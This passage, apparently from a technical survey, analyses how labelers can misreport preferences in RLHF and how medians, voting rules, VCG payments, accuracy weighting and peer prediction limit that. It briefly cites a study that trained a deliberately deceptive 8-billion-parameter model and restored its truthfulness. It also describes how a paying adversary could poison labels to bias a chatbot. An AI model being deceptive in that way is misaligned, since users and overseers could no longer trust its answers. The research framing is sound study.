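Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the idea in an algorithm they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It pays nobody for honesty and works as follows:

1. For each labeler, compute the MLE of their weights from their own n labels.
2. Around each estimate, form a confidence set of all the weight vectors within a distance of about √((d + log(k/δ))/n). The distance is measured so that the set is wide in directions where that labeler's comparisons vary little. With probability at least 1 − δ, every labeler's reported θ is in their set.
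3. Pick one vector from each labeler's set and take the median of each weight separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and collect the results in a "median set".
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any vector in the median set gives it.
5. Return the policy with the highest such score.

Suppose three labelers have weights of −1, 0.5 and 3 on brevity. The median is 0.5, so the policy favors short answers. The labeler at −1 would prefer long answers, but claiming −100 leaves the median at 0.5, and claiming anything above 0.5 raises it. Under averaging, a claim of −100 would move the mean from 0.83 to about −32.

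The guarantee also needs a strong assumption: the average features that policies can achieve must form a hyperrectangle, the d-dimensional version of a box. If accuracy and brevity each range from −1 to 1, some policy must achieve every combination of the two, including maximum accuracy with maximum brevity. The best policy for any set of weights then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. So if the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the algorithm would amount to a majority vote on each feature. A labeler could not gain by exaggerating a weight, because only its sign would count, or by reversing the sign, because that would be a vote for the side they oppose.

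Real features often trade off against each other. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. Without the box, labelers can manipulate the median even when the learner reads everyone's weights perfectly. Suppose the only answers available are the earlier a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with (3/4, 0). Three labelers have weights (1, 0.2), (2, 1.2) and (0, 0.6). The medians are 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for brevity, so a scores 0.8, b scores 0.75, and the policy picks a. The first labeler prefers b. If they double their claimed weight on accuracy to 2, the median accuracy weight becomes 2, b beats a by 1.5 to 1.3, and their true reward rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The policy can no longer choose each feature separately, so a lie about one can change the outcome on the other.

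### How much can a lie still gain?

Under the box assumption, the median rule would be exactly strategyproof if labelers could report their weights directly. They provide noisy comparisons instead, and the resulting uncertainty gives them a small incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose the learner knows the brevity weights of the same three labelers, −1, 0.5 and 3, only to within 0.6. The middle labeler's weight could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1, so the median could be negative. The pessimistic algorithm therefore sets brevity to 0, the middle of its range. If the middle labeler claims a weight of 2, their interval becomes 1.4 to 2.6 and the median is certainly positive. The policy then sets brevity to 1, and the labeler gains 0.5 by lying.

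More data narrows the intervals and leaves less to gain in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lie gains labeler i more than

C · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

κ_i measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the worst-covered policy. It is large if some policy depends heavily on a feature that rarely varied in the pairs this person saw. Bounds on a policy's suboptimality usually need good coverage of only the best policy, but this bound needs it for every policy, because the other labelers may have reported anything and so almost any policy might result. If honesty only has to be nearly best when everyone else is honest too, covering the policy that honest reports produce is enough. Labelers cannot affect κ_i, since it depends on which pairs the developer shows them, not on how they label them.

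Halving the bound on the gain takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The constant C contains a factor of 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), where R is the largest possible size of a reward. That factor is about 5 for R = 1 and 22 for R = 3.

Suppose there are 100 labelers and ten features, each ranging from −1 to 1. Suppose also that each labeler's weight vector has length 1, the feature differences in the comparisons are independent with variance 1, and any other constants are 1. At 1,000 comparisons per labeler and 95% confidence, the bound on what a labeler can gain by lying is about 11, which is uninformative because no lie could gain more than 6.3. The bound falls to about 0.6, a tenth of that maximum, at 300,000 comparisons per labeler, but InstructGPT's 40 contractors supplied at most about 30,000 each. The true gains are probably much smaller than the bound because the proof is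 deliberately coarse at this step, but a developer could not cite the theorem as evidence that labelers have nothing to gain.

### What the median costs in welfare

If everyone is honest, the paper bounds the policy's suboptimality by

C · √(d·log(k/δ)/k) + C · k · √((d + log(k/δ))/n) · (coverage of the best policy).

The same bound applies if labelers use any weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other labelers do. Under this algorithm, such a strategy can exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign.

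The part of the bound with k outside the square root comes from estimation error. If the number of labelers, k, doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant, so the total amount of data grows eightfold. The factor of k may be an artifact of the proof, which adds up the labelers' errors. If each labeler's report of a given weight shifts by at most some amount, the median of those reports also shifts by at most that amount, however many labelers there are.

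The other part of the bound is the loss from using a median when social welfare depends on the average, and the bound can understate this loss. In the proof in the paper's first version, from March 2025, the median approaches the average as labelers are added because their weights are bounded. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of −0.5 on brevity and 40% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.1, so social welfare favors brevity slightly. The median is −0.5 however many labelers there are, so the policy goes to the wrong end of the range. The rule ignores strength of preference so that labelers can't gain by exaggerating, but this means it also ignores when the smaller group cares more.

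### Voting on one choice at a time

A more recent paper gets exact strategyproofness by setting the estimation problem aside. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that people report their weights directly and ask which ways of combining the reports are strategyproof. In their model, every query the deployed AI faces offers exactly two options. They summarize a policy by its impact,

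ψ = average over queries of (features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (probability of choosing option 1 − 1/2).

This vector, ψ, measures how much more of each feature the policy delivers than a coin flip would. A labeler's reward relative to a coin flip is then θ·ψ. Standard results from mechanism design apply because rewards are linear in ψ and the achievable values of ψ form a convex set.

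According to one of these, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each labeler the impact they report liking most from a menu that depends only on the other labelers' reports. Averaging fails this test in the earlier example. Given labeler 2's report, labeler 1 can get either a or b by changing their own report. Labeler 1 prefers b, but an honest report gets them a. The menu condition is easy to check for a given rule, but it doesn't provide a list of the rules that satisfy it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe finding a full list as a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few alternatives.

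They therefore consider a simple family of rules. For each query, the rule counts only which option each labeler's reported weights favor, as one vote. It can combine the votes in any way, as long as gaining a vote never makes an option less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote is always followed. Majority voting, weighted voting and supermajority rules all qualify.

This rule is strategyproof. A labeler's total reward is a sum over queries, and on each query their vote can only move the result toward the option they voted for. Their best vote is therefore for the option they really prefer, and reporting their true weight vector casts that vote on every query. Claiming stronger preferences changes nothing, because only the direction of each vote counts.

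Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The rule picks one labeler at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and the AI does what that person would want. Everyone's expected reward is the same whether the rule draws one labeler for all queries or a new one for each. On the choice between a and b, labeler 1 votes for b and labeler 2 for a, so with equal probabilities each answer comes up half the time. Labeler 1's false report of (1, −1) still counts as a vote for b, so labeler 1 gains nothing by lying. Average welfare is 0.4375, compared with 0.5 under averaging with honest reports and 0.375 under averaging when labeler 1 lies.

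The developer can use a single model with some randomness in its choices instead of keeping a separate model for each labeler and drawing lots between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model can give every labeler the same expected reward as the lottery, or come as close as desired. To build it, the developer must know roughly which queries the AI will face.

### Why pooled RLHF is sometimes a fair vote

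Pooled RLHF uses a single reward model for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if the training queries resemble the deployment queries, it has the same impact as a lottery that picks a labeler at random for each query and follows the label that person would give.

If labelers always choose the option they prefer, each label is a vote, and pooled RLHF belongs to the family of voting rules above and is strategyproof. If every labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship.

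With Bradley–Terry noise the rule is no longer strategyproof, because labelers can express how strongly they prefer an option. Suppose ten people label equally, and one of them has a reward gap of 1 on some query. That person's honest labels favor their preferred option 73% of the time. If they label as though the gap were 3, the share rises to 95%, and the deployed model chooses their option about 2.2 percentage points more often. Claiming a gap of 5 would gain a little more. A larger exaggeration always gains more than a smaller one, so no exaggeration is optimal.

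The incentive to exaggerate is limited, though. On this query the labeler could never gain more than 2.7 percentage points, because they supply a tenth of the labels and 73% of those already favor the option they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the difference between honest pooled RLHF and random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive, although their bound depends on the comparison each labeler finds closest. If everyone exaggerates without limit, each labeler labels a given comparison the same way every time, and the outcome is random dictatorship.

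Whether exaggeration is bad depends on the labelers' preferences. When all labelers favor the same option by 1, exaggeration raises the chance of the better option from 73% to nearly 100%. In the earlier case of one labeler who favors A by 4 and two who favor B by 1.5, it lowers the chance of A, the better option, from 45% to 33%. It is also unclear whether exaggeration is lying, because labelers exaggerate by choosing their preferred option more consistently, and a labeler who reads each pair more carefully may do the same.

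### How much welfare does random dictatorship lose?

Random dictatorship can do worse than flipping a coin. Suppose one labeler in ten prefers option A by 10 and the other nine prefer option B by 1. A is better on average, by 0.1, but random dictatorship chooses B 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no choice of lottery weights rules out such cases.

They also measured the loss on four sets of real choices. They fitted a weight vector for each participant, then compared an equal-chance random dictatorship with the policy that maximizes average reward. That policy gains reward over coin flipping, and the loss is the share of this gain that is lost under random dictatorship. The majority margin is the average difference between the majority's share and the minority's. The last column comes from a separate check of how often the fitted weights predicted held-out choices.

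| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients who need a transplant | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | Groups to spare in a crash | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

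Losses are larger where people disagree more. If everyone cared equally about every query and the majority were always the same size, the loss would be 1 minus the margin, or 34% for kidneys and 59% for the Moral Machine. The measured losses are lower because people agree more on the queries where more welfare is at stake. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on which features were good and differed over how much each feature mattered.

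The Moral Machine figure deserves less trust than the others. The fitted weights predicted only 60% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably error in the fits. The food data come from just 19 people. The Community Alignment result is the most relevant to chatbots and covers 2,387 people, but it reduces each answer to 15 features, with no claim that 15 are enough in practice.

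A quarter of the achievable welfare is a lot to lose in exchange for honest labels. Majority voting on each query is also strategyproof and might lose less, since it loses nothing on queries where the majority's choice is also the best on average. The experiments did not include it.

### How both results can be true

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof rules must sometimes do terribly, yet Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of strategyproof rules that did tolerably on real data. The two results are compatible partly because the newer paper doesn't guarantee good welfare in the worst case. Its rules respect unanimity, but they can still do worse than a coin flip, as the one-in-ten example shows.

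The remaining difference is the number of options. The impossibility proof uses one request with many possible answers, which people may rank in any order, while Wojtowicz and colleagues allow only two options per query. A vote between two fixed options is a duple, one of the two ingredients that Gibbard's theorem permits, and they use a separate duple for each query. Duples do badly in the impossibility proof because the best answer may be missing from the pair. That loss can't arise in the newer model, where each policy is compared only with the better of the two options offered.

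Linear rewards also matter. If people could have any preferences over the possible impacts, earlier theorems imply that random dictatorship would be the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity. With linear rewards, a labeler's total reward is the sum of separate contributions from each query, so their votes on different queries do not interfere. For the median, the box assumption similarly prevents interference between features.

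A chatbot does not fit either description neatly, because it can give a vast number of answers to any request and the features of those answers constrain each other. A developer could make the problem fit by generating two candidate answers each time and having labelers vote between them. The votes would then be hard to manipulate, but the chatbot could never give a third answer that everyone liked better, and whoever chose the candidates would have a great deal of power.

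The votes would also not be exactly strategyproof if the developer had to infer them. Nobody can ask thousands of labelers about every request, so the developer would predict most votes from weights fitted to past comparisons. A labeler with a slight preference would then have reason to exaggerate it so that the learner gets its direction right, as the middle labeler did in the brevity example.

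## Can payments or accuracy scores make labelers honest?

Strategyproof rules without payments lose welfare partly because they have to ignore how strongly people care. If the developer can charge people for their influence, it can count strength of preference without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate it. The developer can also reward labelers for accuracy or for agreeing with their peers. Those rewards suit people who label for money but do much less to restrain people who want to change the model.

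### Charging people for their influence

The standard way to charge for influence is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each party states how much money each option is worth to it. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total stated value and charges each party for the loss it imposes on the others.

Suppose three parties share an AI and must choose between models A and B. Party 1 values A at 5, and parties 2 and 3 each value B at 3. Each party values the other model at 0.

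| Party 1's stated value for A | Winner | Party 1 pays | Parties 2 and 3 each pay | Party 1's true net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, honest | B, by 6 to 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 7, false | A, by 7 to 6 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

With honest reports, B wins. Without party 2, A would have won by 5 to 3, and the other two parties would have received a total value of 5 instead of 3. Party 2 therefore pays the difference of 2, and so does party 3. If party 1 claims that A is worth 7, A wins and the others lose 6, so party 1 pays 6 for an outcome it values at 5.

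Under VCG, a party ends up with its own true value for the winner, plus the others' stated values for it, minus an amount that the party's report cannot change. The rule maximizes the total of the stated values, so if a party reports honestly, the rule maximizes what that party ends up with. This holds whatever the others report, so VCG is strategyproof. It also picks the best option overall when everyone is honest. The 1/k limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues proved does not apply, because it concerns rules without payments.

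Parties can still gain by lying together. If parties 2 and 3 both claim that B is worth 6, B wins by 12 to 5 and would still win if either one were removed, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same. Because VCG measures value in money, a rich party that cares a little can also outbid a poor one that cares a lot.

### Learning the bids from comparisons

Few people could say what a model's behavior is worth to them in money. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) replace VCG's bids with comparisons. A planner divides a resource among k people, each with a private cost that is linear in d known features. The planner asks each person for n comparisons, chosen in advance to be the most informative, then fits a separate Bradley–Terry MLE to each person's answers and runs VCG as if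 the estimated costs were bids. With ten features, 55 different pairs are enough, and the planner can ask about them repeatedly.

Each person's labels have to be fitted separately. VCG works because a person's report cannot change the part of their payment that comes from the others' values, but in a pooled fit, one person's false labels would change everyone's estimated costs.

Estimation error makes the guarantee approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more by lying than an amount of order

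d·√(log(1/δ)/n),

ignoring other logarithmic factors. An honest person can lose up to the same amount by taking part. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most about k times that amount. As with the median rule, halving the bound on a liar's gain takes four times as many comparisons. But this guarantee covers any pattern of false answers, including ones that no weight vector could produce, and the available options do not have to form a box.

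In the repeated version, the planner alternates between asking questions and acting on the answers, and spends longer acting each time. Everyone gets a fixed payment for answering, whatever they answer. Over T rounds, the number of question rounds grows as T^(2/3), and the losses from estimation error in the other rounds add up to the same order. A liar's total gain is at most of order d·T^(2/3). The regret, which is the total welfare lost compared with the best allocation in every round, is at most about k times that bound. Per round, both bounds shrink as 1/T^(1/3), so honesty becomes exactly optimal only in the limit, and a thousand times as many rounds makes the bounds only ten times smaller.

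Landolt and colleagues simulated households that adjust their heating and cooling when the electricity grid needs it. After 1,000 comparisons, overstating costs raised a household's payoff by up to 0.22 if the planner paid people their estimated costs, and by up to 0.03 under VCG. The simulation did not involve an AI model. The theory also assumes that the planner knows how consistently each person's choices follow their costs, because careful answers would otherwise look like high costs.

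### Payments for groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as the departments of a company, that share the cost of fine-tuning one language model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. Training maximizes the members' total reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer, but not equal value, can always gain by understating the value of its least favorite.

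For example, suppose there are two groups of one member each, and the starting model gives two answers equally often. Group 1 values the answers at 1 and 0.5, and group 2 values them at 0.5 and 1. With honest reports and a training penalty of weight 1, the trained model still gives each answer half the time. If group 1 claims that the second answer is worth 0, the trained model gives the first one 62% of the time, and group 1's true value rises by 0.06. But under the payment rule of Sun and colleagues, which extends VCG to include the training penalty, group 1's charge rises by 0.09, so the lie leaves group 1 worse off.

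These payments make the training rule strategyproof. If errors shift the rewards the developer uses by at most b, a group of w members can gain at most 2wb by lying. Sun and colleagues also prove that, with the most common penalty, any other strategyproof payment differs from theirs only by an amount the group's own report can't affect. The result doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective is not a sum over groups.

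The main drawback is the extra computation. To find what a group owes, the developer has to train another model without that group, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. The developer can instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, which adds no training but loses the exact guarantee. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make some charges negative, so the developer pays those groups.

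In tests with Llama-2 7B, an open-weight language model, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better when it exaggerated either its size or its disagreement with the other group, but the payments canceled the gain. The experiment saved computation by selecting from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

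### Weighting labelers by past accuracy

A platform that cannot charge people can use influence itself as the reward. In Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, such as whether a road is congested. The platform averages the reports, giving some workers more weight than others, and fine-tunes a model on the result. Once road sensors reveal the truth, it updates every worker's weight:

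new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error),

where α is a step size. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion. The expected squared error is 0.24 if they report 0.6, 0.28 if they report 0.8 and 0.4 if they report 1. Honesty gives the smallest expected error, and since the weight falls in proportion to the error, it also gives the largest expected weight.

Other weight updates can remove the incentive to report honestly. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, multiplies a worker's weight by an exponential of the error, so large errors reduce the weight less than proportionally. If the multiplier is exp(−squared error), the same worker does best by reporting about 0.7. When a method infers the truth from the reports themselves, a worker can also gain weight by siding with the majority.

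With k workers and T rounds, Hao and Duan prove that the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate worker by at most 3√(T·ln k/2). The average excess per round therefore tends to zero, but slowly. For 50 workers, the bound per round is 0.19 after 500 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. For comparison, always reporting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 per round. Their example of a round is a weekly update, so 500 rounds would take almost ten years.

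In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could consult only one worker per round, a modified rule chose the best one nearly 80% of the time by round 2,500. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to judge from radio measurements whether a WiFi channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, their rule scored higher than Hedge, the median and the other methods they tested. However, the score counts only test questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right, so it doesn't reflect any that fine-tuning made worse.

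The proof of honesty assumes that workers care about their raw weight or the pay attached to it. But a worker's influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight, and someone who wants a larger share may gain slightly by slightly distorting their reports.

The method also needs a truth that the platform can check later, though the check can be imperfect. If the sensors are wrong with probability v, a worker's best report differs from their honest one by at most v. But no sensor can determine whether a chatbot's answer is too blunt. Giving one worker 90% of the weight is reasonable if that worker knows the roads best, but it makes little sense when workers differ in taste.

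### Paying for agreement when nobody can check the answer

Developers can also monitor effort by mixing in golden questions, which have known answers, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that differing preferences make it hard to tell whether a labeler is really trying. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that expert checks perform poorly for a similar reason, and propose checking whether labelers make the same choice when a question is repeated. Someone who always picks the longer response would pass that check with little effort.

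Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their reports relate to other people's. Paying for simple agreement fails because everyone can agree perfectly by always choosing the first answer. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) solves this by subtracting the agreement expected from how often each labeler gives each answer. Suppose two honest labelers agree 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's labelers did, and each picks the first answer half the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so each earns 0.226 units per comparison on average. If both always pick the first answer, they agree 100% of the time, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Labelers who click at random also earn nothing on average.

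The developer can then scale the payments until effort is worthwhile, as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) explains. If a labeler values the effort of a careful comparison at 10 cents, a unit has to be worth more than 44 cents.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for comparisons. Suppose a labeler compares A with B, one peer compares a third answer, C, with B, and another peer compares C with A. If the labeler finds A better than B, that is evidence that A is good and B is bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Reporting that A is better therefore earns 2 if the peers prefer C to B and A to C, loses 2 if they prefer B to C and C to A, and otherwise earns nothing. Reporting that B is better has the opposite payoffs.

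Under this scheme, each labeler does best by being honest if the others are honest, which makes honesty what game theorists call a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one where everyone reverses every label, which pays the same.

The guarantee assumes that everyone sees a noisy version of one shared ranking. Suppose instead that 84% of labelers rank the answers A, C, B and the other 16% rank them B, C, A. Someone who knows they are in the minority loses 1.36 on average by honestly reporting that they prefer B to A, and earns 1.36 by copying the majority. In tests on real data about sushi and music, which did not fit the assumptions perfectly, honest reports still earned more than misreports.

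*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme for whole rankings, which pays labelers for each pair of answers that they and a randomly chosen peer rank the same way. A ranking of four answers has six such pairs. If everyone sees a noisy version of the same ranking and the peer is honest, then for any given amount, honesty maximizes a labeler's chance of earning at least that much. This matters for workers who dislike risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that under traditional schemes, honesty maximizes only the expected score, which is enough only if workers value each extra unit equally.

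But labelers could also agree perfectly by ranking answers in the order they appear on the screen. The proof that labelers earn the most by being honest assumes that they cannot coordinate through outside cues like this. A developer can shuffle the order for each person, but labelers could rank by length instead.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model labelers who choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They want a payment rule that prevents labelers from settling on uninformed answers, makes honesty a best or nearly best choice when the others are honest, and meets a standard for effort. They propose one called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but only hope to prove that it has all three properties.

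### What if labelers care more about the model than the pay?

| Mechanism | Motive it removes | Does it rely on the others being honest? |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Misreporting to get a better model for oneself | No, but it does not stop groups from colluding |
| Accuracy weighting | Misreporting to gain weight or pay | No, but it needs a truth to check against |
| Peer prediction | Saving effort or misreporting to earn more | Yes |

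Peer prediction and accuracy weighting assume that labelers care only about their reward. That assumption suits AI systems better than people, because a developer can train a model to pursue the score but can't give a person new goals this way. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive, and recovered most of the lost truthfulness.

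A labeler with a stake in the model may lie and accept lower pay. In the example based on InstructGPT, suppose a unit is worth 50 cents. An honest labeler earns about 11 cents per comparison, and one who reverses every label loses about 11 cents. Submitting a thousand false labels instead of honest ones therefore costs a labeler $226, which a company might spend to make a chatbot recommend its products. Higher payments would make lying more expensive, but the developer would also have to pay more for every honest label. With accuracy weighting, an attacker could report accurately for months and then use the accumulated weight to lie about the one question they care about.

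Under VCG, the charge rises with the loss a report causes the other labelers. This deters anyone who would gain less than the others lose. It would not stop a saboteur willing to pay more to ruin the model than everyone else would pay to keep it working.

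## Does either guarantee imply the other?

Neither guarantee implies the other. A rule can limit the damage from a bad report and still make lying worthwhile, and a rule that never makes lying worthwhile can still let one bad report ruin the result. An example with five labelers and one setting is enough to show both cases.

### Five labelers and one setting

Suppose five labelers share an assistant with a single setting, which controls how long its answers are and can be any number. The labelers' ideal settings are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to their ideal. They report their ideals directly instead of comparing answers, so the example has no estimation error.

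The developer could use the mean of the reports, the median, or a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) studies the trimmed mean as a defense against an adversary who tampers with the data. Here it drops the lowest and highest reports. The table shows what happens if the labeler at 0.6 reports 1.0 instead.

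| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | Result after the lie | Liar's distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.52 | falls from 0.16 to 0.08 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.433 | 0.5 | falls from 0.167 to 0.1 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | stays at 0.2 |

Under the mean, this labeler can set the result to any value. A report of 1.4 would make it exactly 0.6, and a report of 100 would make it 20.3. Under the trimmed mean, the result stays between 0.267 and 0.5 whatever the labeler reports. This is a small corruption-robust guarantee, because the damage is limited even when a fifth of the data is arbitrary.

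The lie benefits the person who tells it, even though the trimmed mean discards the false report. With honest reports, the rule drops 0.8 as the highest and keeps 0.6. After the lie, it drops 1.0 instead, so 0.8 enters the average in place of 0.6.

For small lies, the trimmed mean is easier to exploit than the mean. If the labeler reports 0.8 instead of 0.6, the mean rises by 0.04 and the trimmed mean by 0.067, because the trimmed mean averages only three of the five reports.

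Banks had the same opportunity with LIBOR, for decades a benchmark interest rate for loans. Its administrators asked a panel of banks for their borrowing rates and took a trimmed mean. *Interest Rate Manipulation Detection using Time Series Clustering Approach* (2012) gives a hypothetical example with ten banks, in which one bank alone lowers LIBOR from 3.04168% to 3.0334% by submitting a very low rate. That is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but on $10 billion of loans it comes to about $830,000 a year.

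### Why limited influence is not enough

Statisticians measure how much a rule responds to a report with its influence function. Start with a large population of reports, F, and replace a tiny share t of it with reports at x. If T is the rule, the influence of a report at x is

IF(x) = limit, as t goes to 0, of [ T((1 − t)·F + t·(reports at x)) − T(F) ] / t.

So if IF(x) is 2, replacing 1% of the population with reports at x moves the result by about 0.02.

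The influence of x on the mean is its distance from the mean, so it has no limit. Its influence on the trimmed mean grows linearly up to the cutoffs and stays constant beyond them (*Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, 2021). Its influence on the median depends only on whether x is above or below the median. The table gives the values for a standard normal population, which is centered on 0, and a trimmed mean that drops 20% from each end.

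| Report x | Influence on the mean | Influence on the trimmed mean | Influence on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

A researcher concerned with robustness looks at the bottom of the table, where a report's influence on the trimmed mean and the median has stopped growing. This limit on influence covers only tiny amounts of corruption, so for larger amounts the researcher needs the breakdown point. A researcher concerned with incentives compares the rows. Someone whose ideal is 0.5 can raise their influence on the trimmed mean from 0.83 to 1.40 by claiming that their ideal is 1. They gain nothing by doing this under the median, because 0.5 and 1 are on the same side of it.

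In one dimension, exaggeration stops helping a labeler only if a report's influence depends on which side of the result it is on, not on how far away it is. Economists call the formal version of this condition uncompromisingness. It requires the result of an honest report to lie between the labeler's ideal and any result the labeler could produce by lying, so a lie can only move the result further from that ideal or leave it unchanged. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) traces the condition to Moulin's 1980 paper and a 1983 generalization by Border and Jordan. It also proves that the condition is equivalent to strategyproofness when people report an interval instead of a single ideal.

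In the five-labeler example, the trimmed mean fails this test because the honest result of 0.433 does not lie between 0.6 and the 0.5 that the lie produces. The median passes because the labeler at 0.6 can produce any result from 0.3 to 0.4, and the honest result of 0.4 is the closest of these to 0.6.

Trimming more reports brings the trimmed mean closer to the median. *From Means to Medians* (2025) analyzes how much a benchmark's designer should trim when traders can pay to distort prices. The best amount of trimming increases, bringing the benchmark closer to the median, as the fixed cost of manipulating a price grows relative to the cost that increases with the size of the distortion. A labeler who has decided to lie can usually exaggerate more with almost no extra effort, so the same reasoning would favor the median for labels. However, the analysis assumes that the undistorted prices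 nearly agree, whereas labelers often have different ideals.

### The best lie is just inside the cutoff

Under the trimmed mean, a labeler is not penalized for an extreme lie. In the example, a report of 0.8 gets the labeler the best available result, and so does any higher report. Some other rules discard suspicious reports without dropping any from the other end. For example, the developer could discard every report more than 0.5 from the median and average the rest.

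| Report from the labeler at 0.6 | Discarded? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, honest | no | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | no | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | yes | 0.40 |

Now a labeler who tells a lie of 1.0 loses their vote and ends up worse off than if they had been honest. But a lie of 0.9 works as well as any lie against the trimmed mean. Each further exaggeration up to the cutoff moves the result in the labeler's favor, so the best lie is the largest one within the cutoff. Hiding the cutoff would make labelers more careful, but any exaggeration that is certain to stay inside it would still help them. The trimmed-likelihood algorithm, which drops the labels that look least probable, is vulnerable to the same kind of restrained lie.

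The most ambitious robust methods for language models have this feature too. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) argue that limiting a false label's influence is not enough. They want the influence to fall to zero as the label becomes more extreme, which statisticians call redescending. They prove that DPO and four of its variants, including robust DPO and Dr. DPO, lack this property. In plain DPO and Dr. DPO, the influence of an extreme false label levels off at a constant, much as it does for the trimmed mean.

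Their own method, Hölder-DPO, reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability. In plain DPO, a label with probability p under the model has influence proportional to 1 − p, so the least likely labels have the most influence. Hölder-DPO multiplies this influence by p^γ, where γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. With γ = 1, a label with a probability of 1% has an influence of about 0.01 instead of 0.99.

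The product p^γ(1 − p) is largest when p = γ/(1 + γ), which is one half when γ is 1. A strategic labeler should therefore answer the obvious comparisons truthfully and lie about those to which the model gives roughly even odds. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that an accurate model would give flipped labels a probability near zero. This is plausible for careless mistakes on easy questions, but a labeler who wants to shift the model has good reason to choose flips that violate the assumption. The paper suggests that finding mislabeled data would also encourage better feedback. That may well work for careless labelers, but strategic ones could learn to lie in ways that are harder to detect.

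### The geometric median

The median of several numbers is both robust and strategyproof, but most AI systems have more than one setting. A common extension to several dimensions is the geometric median, the point z that minimizes the total straight-line distance to everyone's report:

minimize ‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − x_k‖ over z.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) describe the geometric median as a tug-of-war in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. Each labeler pulls the result toward their report with a force of 1, however far away the report is, and the result settles where the forces cancel. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median.

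The rule is very robust. Suppose a group of S labelers collude against a larger group of T honest ones. Let Δ be the distance from the honest group's own geometric median to the honest report furthest from it. Then the colluders cannot move the result further from that median than

Δ / √(1 − (S/T)²).

If 20% of labelers collude, the limit is 1.03Δ. At 40% it is 1.34Δ, and even at 49% it is only 3.6Δ.

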